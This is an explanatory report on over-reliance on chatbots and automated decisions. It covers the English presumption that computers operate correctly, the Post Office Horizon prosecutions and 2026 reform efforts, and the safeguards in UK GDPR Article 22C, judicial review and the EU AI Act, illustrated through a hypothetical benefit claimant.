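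The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. The estimated effect was similar when the chatbot was right but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth probably made people more likely to agree in general. It did not significantly lower their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

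Neither the chatbot's tone nor whether it was right had a detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 doing so for none. People with more trust in chatbots checked less.

Participants who visited a greater number of ordinary websites were not more accurate, but the researchers had picked questions on which search results were misleading. Participants who consulted another AI tool were more accurate. Because participants chose how to check, that may reflect differences between those who consulted one and those who didn't.

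Much less is known about how people rely on chatbots that carry the name of a hospital, bank or government department. Blanchard and colleagues found very little direct evidence on such chatbots and could not say whether people check them less than they check a search engine. Wischnewski and colleagues report that a good reputation and a human-like manner both raise trust in a system, although neither makes it more reliable. It is reasonable to expect claimants to check an answer less when it comes from the benefit agency's own website, but nobody appears to have measured this.

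### The effects compared

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short experiments, mostly on paid volunteers. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers on trust calibration published between 1992 and 2023 and found no field studies. In the table, "missing" means none of the experiments described above measured the effect.

| Change | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
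| Reasons for the AI's answer | Often higher; no clear change with evidence alongside | Often lower; no clear change with evidence alongside | People open fewer documents |
| Explanation that makes errors easy to see | Lower on hard tasks | Missing | Checking is easier |
| Calibrated confidence score | Missing: no comparison with and without a score | Missing | Missing |
| First-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but") | Lower in a medical search task | Missing | Missing |
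| Abstention on some cases | Missing: the advice was always sound | Lower among self-rated experts; no clear change among others | Experts report less burden |
| Cognitive forcing | Lower on one of two measures | Probably somewhat higher | A wait, a click or an extra decision; total time missing |
| General warning | No clear change | Missing | Missing |
| Warning about specific weaknesses | Lower, on limited evidence | Missing | Missing |
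| Warm tone | Higher | Possibly lower | No clear change in checking |
| An organisation's name | Missing | Missing | Missing |

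## What the law presumes about computers and requires of human reviewers

A clearer display may help the heating office's clerk spot a wrong decision, but it doesn't help Ana prove one. Suppose her employer reports her March wages of 780 once, but a fault in the office's software counts them twice. The office sees an income of 1,560, concludes that she lied to get the allowance, and prosecutes her. A criminal court in England or Wales would presume that the computer had been working correctly unless Ana had some evidence that it had not.

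### From traffic lights to accounting software

The presumption that computers are operating correctly is rebuttable, meaning that a court accepts it unless there is evidence to the contrary. Judges first applied it to mechanical instruments such as traffic lights and speedometers, so that prosecutors didn't have to call an engineer in every motoring case. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note by critics of the rule published on Bentham's Gaze, describes one aim of such presumptions as saving "the time and expense of proving the obvious".

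Parliament set a stricter rule for computers in 1984. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred courts from admitting a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

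Prosecutors could satisfy section 69 quite easily. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills and central computer had been working. A witness had to know what the computer was supposed to do, but did not have to be a computer expert.

Even so, the requirement became a burden as computer evidence grew more common. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Courts would then apply the presumption about mechanical instruments, which the Commission made clear included computers, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). Parliament repealed the section, and the presumption has applied to computers since 2000.

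The Commission recognised that defendants who knew nothing about a machine would struggle to produce evidence against it. It thought that rebutting the presumption in such cases "could therefore take very little". The prosecution would then have to prove to the criminal standard that the evidence was reliable. The Commission believed that courts would not convict people merely for failing to produce evidence they had no means of getting.

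Mason, who co-edits a legal textbook on electronic evidence, notes that the Crown Prosecution Service and the Post Office both wanted the repeal. He also cites research by James Christie, who compared the Commission's report with its sources. Christie concluded that the Commission had misunderstood or misrepresented the main writers it relied on, who thought courts should focus on whether computer evidence was reliable.

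### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters ran most of the branches as small businesses. If Horizon calculated that a branch should have more cash than was in the till, the Post Office generally required the subpostmaster to explain the difference or pay it. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters and staff for theft, fraud or false accounting, mostly without involving the police or the Crown Prosecution Service.

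Some of the shortfalls never existed. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch she also ran. The screen didn't clear when she pressed the key, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. The accounts now showed that she had £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short.

A false shortfall of this kind looked exactly like missing cash. Subpostmasters could see their own transactions, but Fujitsu held the detailed system records and a log of known errors. Bentham's Gaze points out that people who don't know how a system fails are unlikely to know which documents to ask for to reveal the failure.

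Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about problems with Horizon. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a bug that had caused accounting errors at dozens of branches, but nobody told the defence. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

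The presumption's role in these convictions is open to dispute. Bentham's Gaze states that the Post Office relied on it, but Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. In Misra's trial, the prosecution did not depend on the presumption alone, because it called a witness to defend Horizon. The rule may have done more harm where defendants pleaded guilty because they had no way to show that the computer was wrong. A lawyer can take a presumption into account when advising a client, even if nobody mentions it in court.

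The evidence came out only when 555 people sued the Post Office together, in a case few subpostmasters could have paid for alone. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not robust, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

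The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then sent many of the convictions back to the courts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in April 2021, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. But individual appeals were slow, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. People covered by the Act did not have to prove that Horizon had caused their shortfall.

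The Act did not cover convictions based on Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for subpostmasters since he was an MP, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The woman in the case had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that by June an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

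### Should courts keep the presumption?

The main argument for the presumption is that computers produce evidence in a huge number of cases. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) mentions fraud, rape and driving offences. If prosecutors had to prove that every computer worked, they would need a witness or a certificate even when nobody doubted the record. Defendants with no real defence could also use the requirement to delay proceedings.

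A second argument is that the Post Office was already breaking the rules. Prosecutors have a continuing duty to disclose material that might help the defence. If the Post Office had disclosed the bugs it knew about, defendants might have rebutted the presumption without a change in the law. This is a good reason to enforce disclosure, but the duty is less useful against faults the prosecutor has never looked for.

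The strongest objection is that prosecutors don't choose records at random, so even if most of a computer's records are correct, many of those that reach court may not be. In an invented example, 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one account out of every 2,000. That makes 60 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 60, the software has handled 99.95% of the accounts correctly, but half of the shortfalls that investigators see are false. A court would therefore be wrong to treat the system's general reliability as good evidence that a particular shortfall was real.

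Bentham's Gaze also objects that the presumption treats "working correctly" as a yes-or-no question. All large programs contain bugs, and a system can produce correct results for years before an unusual sequence of events triggers one. Evidence that Horizon worked at other branches, or at the same branch a month earlier, would therefore not have ruled out an error in the disputed accounts.

Removing the presumption need not require proof that every computer is reliable. At a justice minister's invitation, nine experts led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a two-stage process. Bentham's Gaze proposes using it when someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds and the evidence matters to the outcome.

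In the first stage, the party relying on the evidence would disclose records of known bugs, audits, security standards and how it had handled errors and software changes. It would also have to show that a suitable person had searched for them properly. If the records were inadequate or revealed serious problems, a more detailed examination would follow as the second stage.

Ana could then ask for the office's list of known faults without first guessing that one of them doubled people's wages. A dishonest office could still hide the list, as the Post Office hid information under the existing rules. But well-run software projects keep such records anyway, so if the office produced none, the court would have reason to look further.

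### Reform so far

In May 2022 the justice minister James Cartlidge told Parliament that the presumption had "wide application" and was rebuttable, and the government declined to review it. By January 2025 a new government had asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose.

It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including accounts from systems like Horizon and the output of fraud-detection programs. Text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings would be excluded. This would keep costs down, but the boundary isn't entirely convincing, because a breathalyser also uses software to calculate its result, and drivers lack access to its code just as subpostmasters lacked access to Horizon's.

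The consultation closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). The campaign group JUSTICE supported it, arguing in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and deepfakes made reform more important. But section 69 might not have protected subpostmasters, because if a store detective could vouch for a shop's computer, a Post Office manager might have been able to do the same for Horizon.

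Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment and proposed a more flexible one in March. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors could have kept using undisputed records without calling a witness. Rules of court would have set out how to challenge the rest.

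Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, said he had the impression that the minister, Baroness Levitt, was determined to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation, according to Parallel Parliament. He also described a letter in which she said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice continued to function in these countries. That weakens the argument about cost, though it doesn't show how many errors the stricter rules catch.

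Baroness Kidron accepted that it was a problem that computers are everywhere, but asked how defendants could defend themselves without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence. According to Parallel Parliament, she called the government's plan a "quick fix" and wanted a more careful review of the presumption to follow. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, trusting the minister to continue the work. The Bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026.

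The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee considered a draft on 1 May and discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates.

The draft is much narrower than either amendment. It concerns hearsay, and the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes its purpose as encouraging compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility". One of these conditions, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, is that when computer output depends on information supplied by a person, the party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate.

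Section 129 would help Ana if her employer had filed her wages twice, because the prosecution would have to prove that the filing was right. It would not help if the employer had filed them once and the software had doubled them, because the information supplied would have been accurate and Ana would still have to overcome the presumption.

The draft did not become law with the next set of changes, which the committee signed on 12 June. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, contain nothing on hearsay or computer evidence. A later set could include the draft, but it's doubtful that procedural rules could abolish the presumption, which is a common-law rule. The committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its view that the rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law.

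### Article 22C and its gap

Most people who lose a benefit never face a criminal trial, and for them the law often relies on a human reviewer to correct the computer. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, has covered significant decisions that a computer makes alone using personal data. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, lists four of its safeguards: the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

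The right to information could give Ana evidence if the office tells her the figure it used, 1,560, because she can then dispute it with her payslip. Human intervention helps little if the reviewer sees only the same figure. It would help more if Ana could make her representations first, since the reviewer could then compare the figure with her payslip.

Article 22C does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced it. A claimant can therefore have fewer specific rights when a clerk approves the computer's recommendation than when no clerk is involved. The law assumes that the clerk protects the claimant, but people who supervise reliable machines often miss the machines' errors.

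A clerk who merely signs should not count as "meaningful" human involvement. The law also requires organisations to consider how far a decision relied on profiling, but it does not set a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A clerk who has to sign more claims than she can check is hardly involved in the unchecked ones. But to argue that the clerk's review of her claim was not meaningful, Ana would need to know how long the clerk spent on it, what evidence the clerk saw and how often the clerk overrode the computer.

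Data protection law does give Ana a general right to ask for a copy of her personal data, whoever made the decision. The copy might show the 1,560, but probably not the fault that produced it.

### The duty to inquire

Huq argues that an older rule could partly fill the gap. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers' help.

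According to Huq, an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation may need to inquire into the system as well as the claimant. Suppose the heating office bought a model and never tested it on handwritten claims. A claimant with a handwritten form could argue that the office had no sound basis for relying on the recommendation, even though a clerk had approved it. The claimant would not have to prove that the clerk had been careless.

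However, courts leave authorities a lot of freedom to decide what to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. An office that had read a supplier's test report might meet this standard, even if a better test would have exposed the problem. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether the standard is demanding enough for decisions to which AI contributes significantly. Huq thinks it can work, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more important information about the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision.

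In such a case, the office would have to explain what it knew about the model when it made the decision, because public authorities have a duty to be candid with the court in judicial review. But the claimant would have to start the case with little of this evidence, and few people would risk the cost of going to court over a monthly allowance of 60.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them. Its "high-risk" category includes many systems used to assess eligibility for public benefits or credit. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with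 suitable training and authority.

Article 14 requires makers to enable reviewers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency it calls automation bias. That aim is sensible, but awareness is a weak remedy. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The power to override the system is more useful, provided the reviewer also has independent evidence and time to consider it.

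Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the article is now expected to apply to systems used in areas such as benefits and credit from 2 December 2027.

The Act's explanatory text also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. So the Act would probably cover the heating office's trained model but not its original program, which had the income limit written into the code. Conventional programs can still do a lot of harm, as Tennessee's TEDS and the averaging in Robodebt show.

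If Ana lived in an EU country, Article 14 alone would not entitle her to see the reviewer's training record or the system's error rate. Article 86 would help her more, because it gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a human made the final choice. She would still need access to her data to check whether the explanation was true.

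The table compares what each measure offers someone in Ana's position.

| Measure | Evidence for the decision subject | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22C | Information about the decision | Does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved |
| *Tameside* duty, as Huq would apply it | What the authority knew about the system, if the case reaches court | High cost and a demanding test for the claimant |
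| Article 14 | None directly | Depends on the reviewer noticing the error |
| Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision | The explanation may repeat wrong data |
| Marshall's disclosure process (proposed) | Known bugs, audits and error records | Covers only disputes in court, and relies on an honest search |

Even the best of these measures may leave a claimant without enough proof. Under Article 22C, Ana could obtain the figure of 1,560 and use her payslip to show that it was wrong. She could win her appeal without explaining the software fault. But someone refused by a trained model for no stated reason would have no figure to correct, even if a reviewer had signed the decision.
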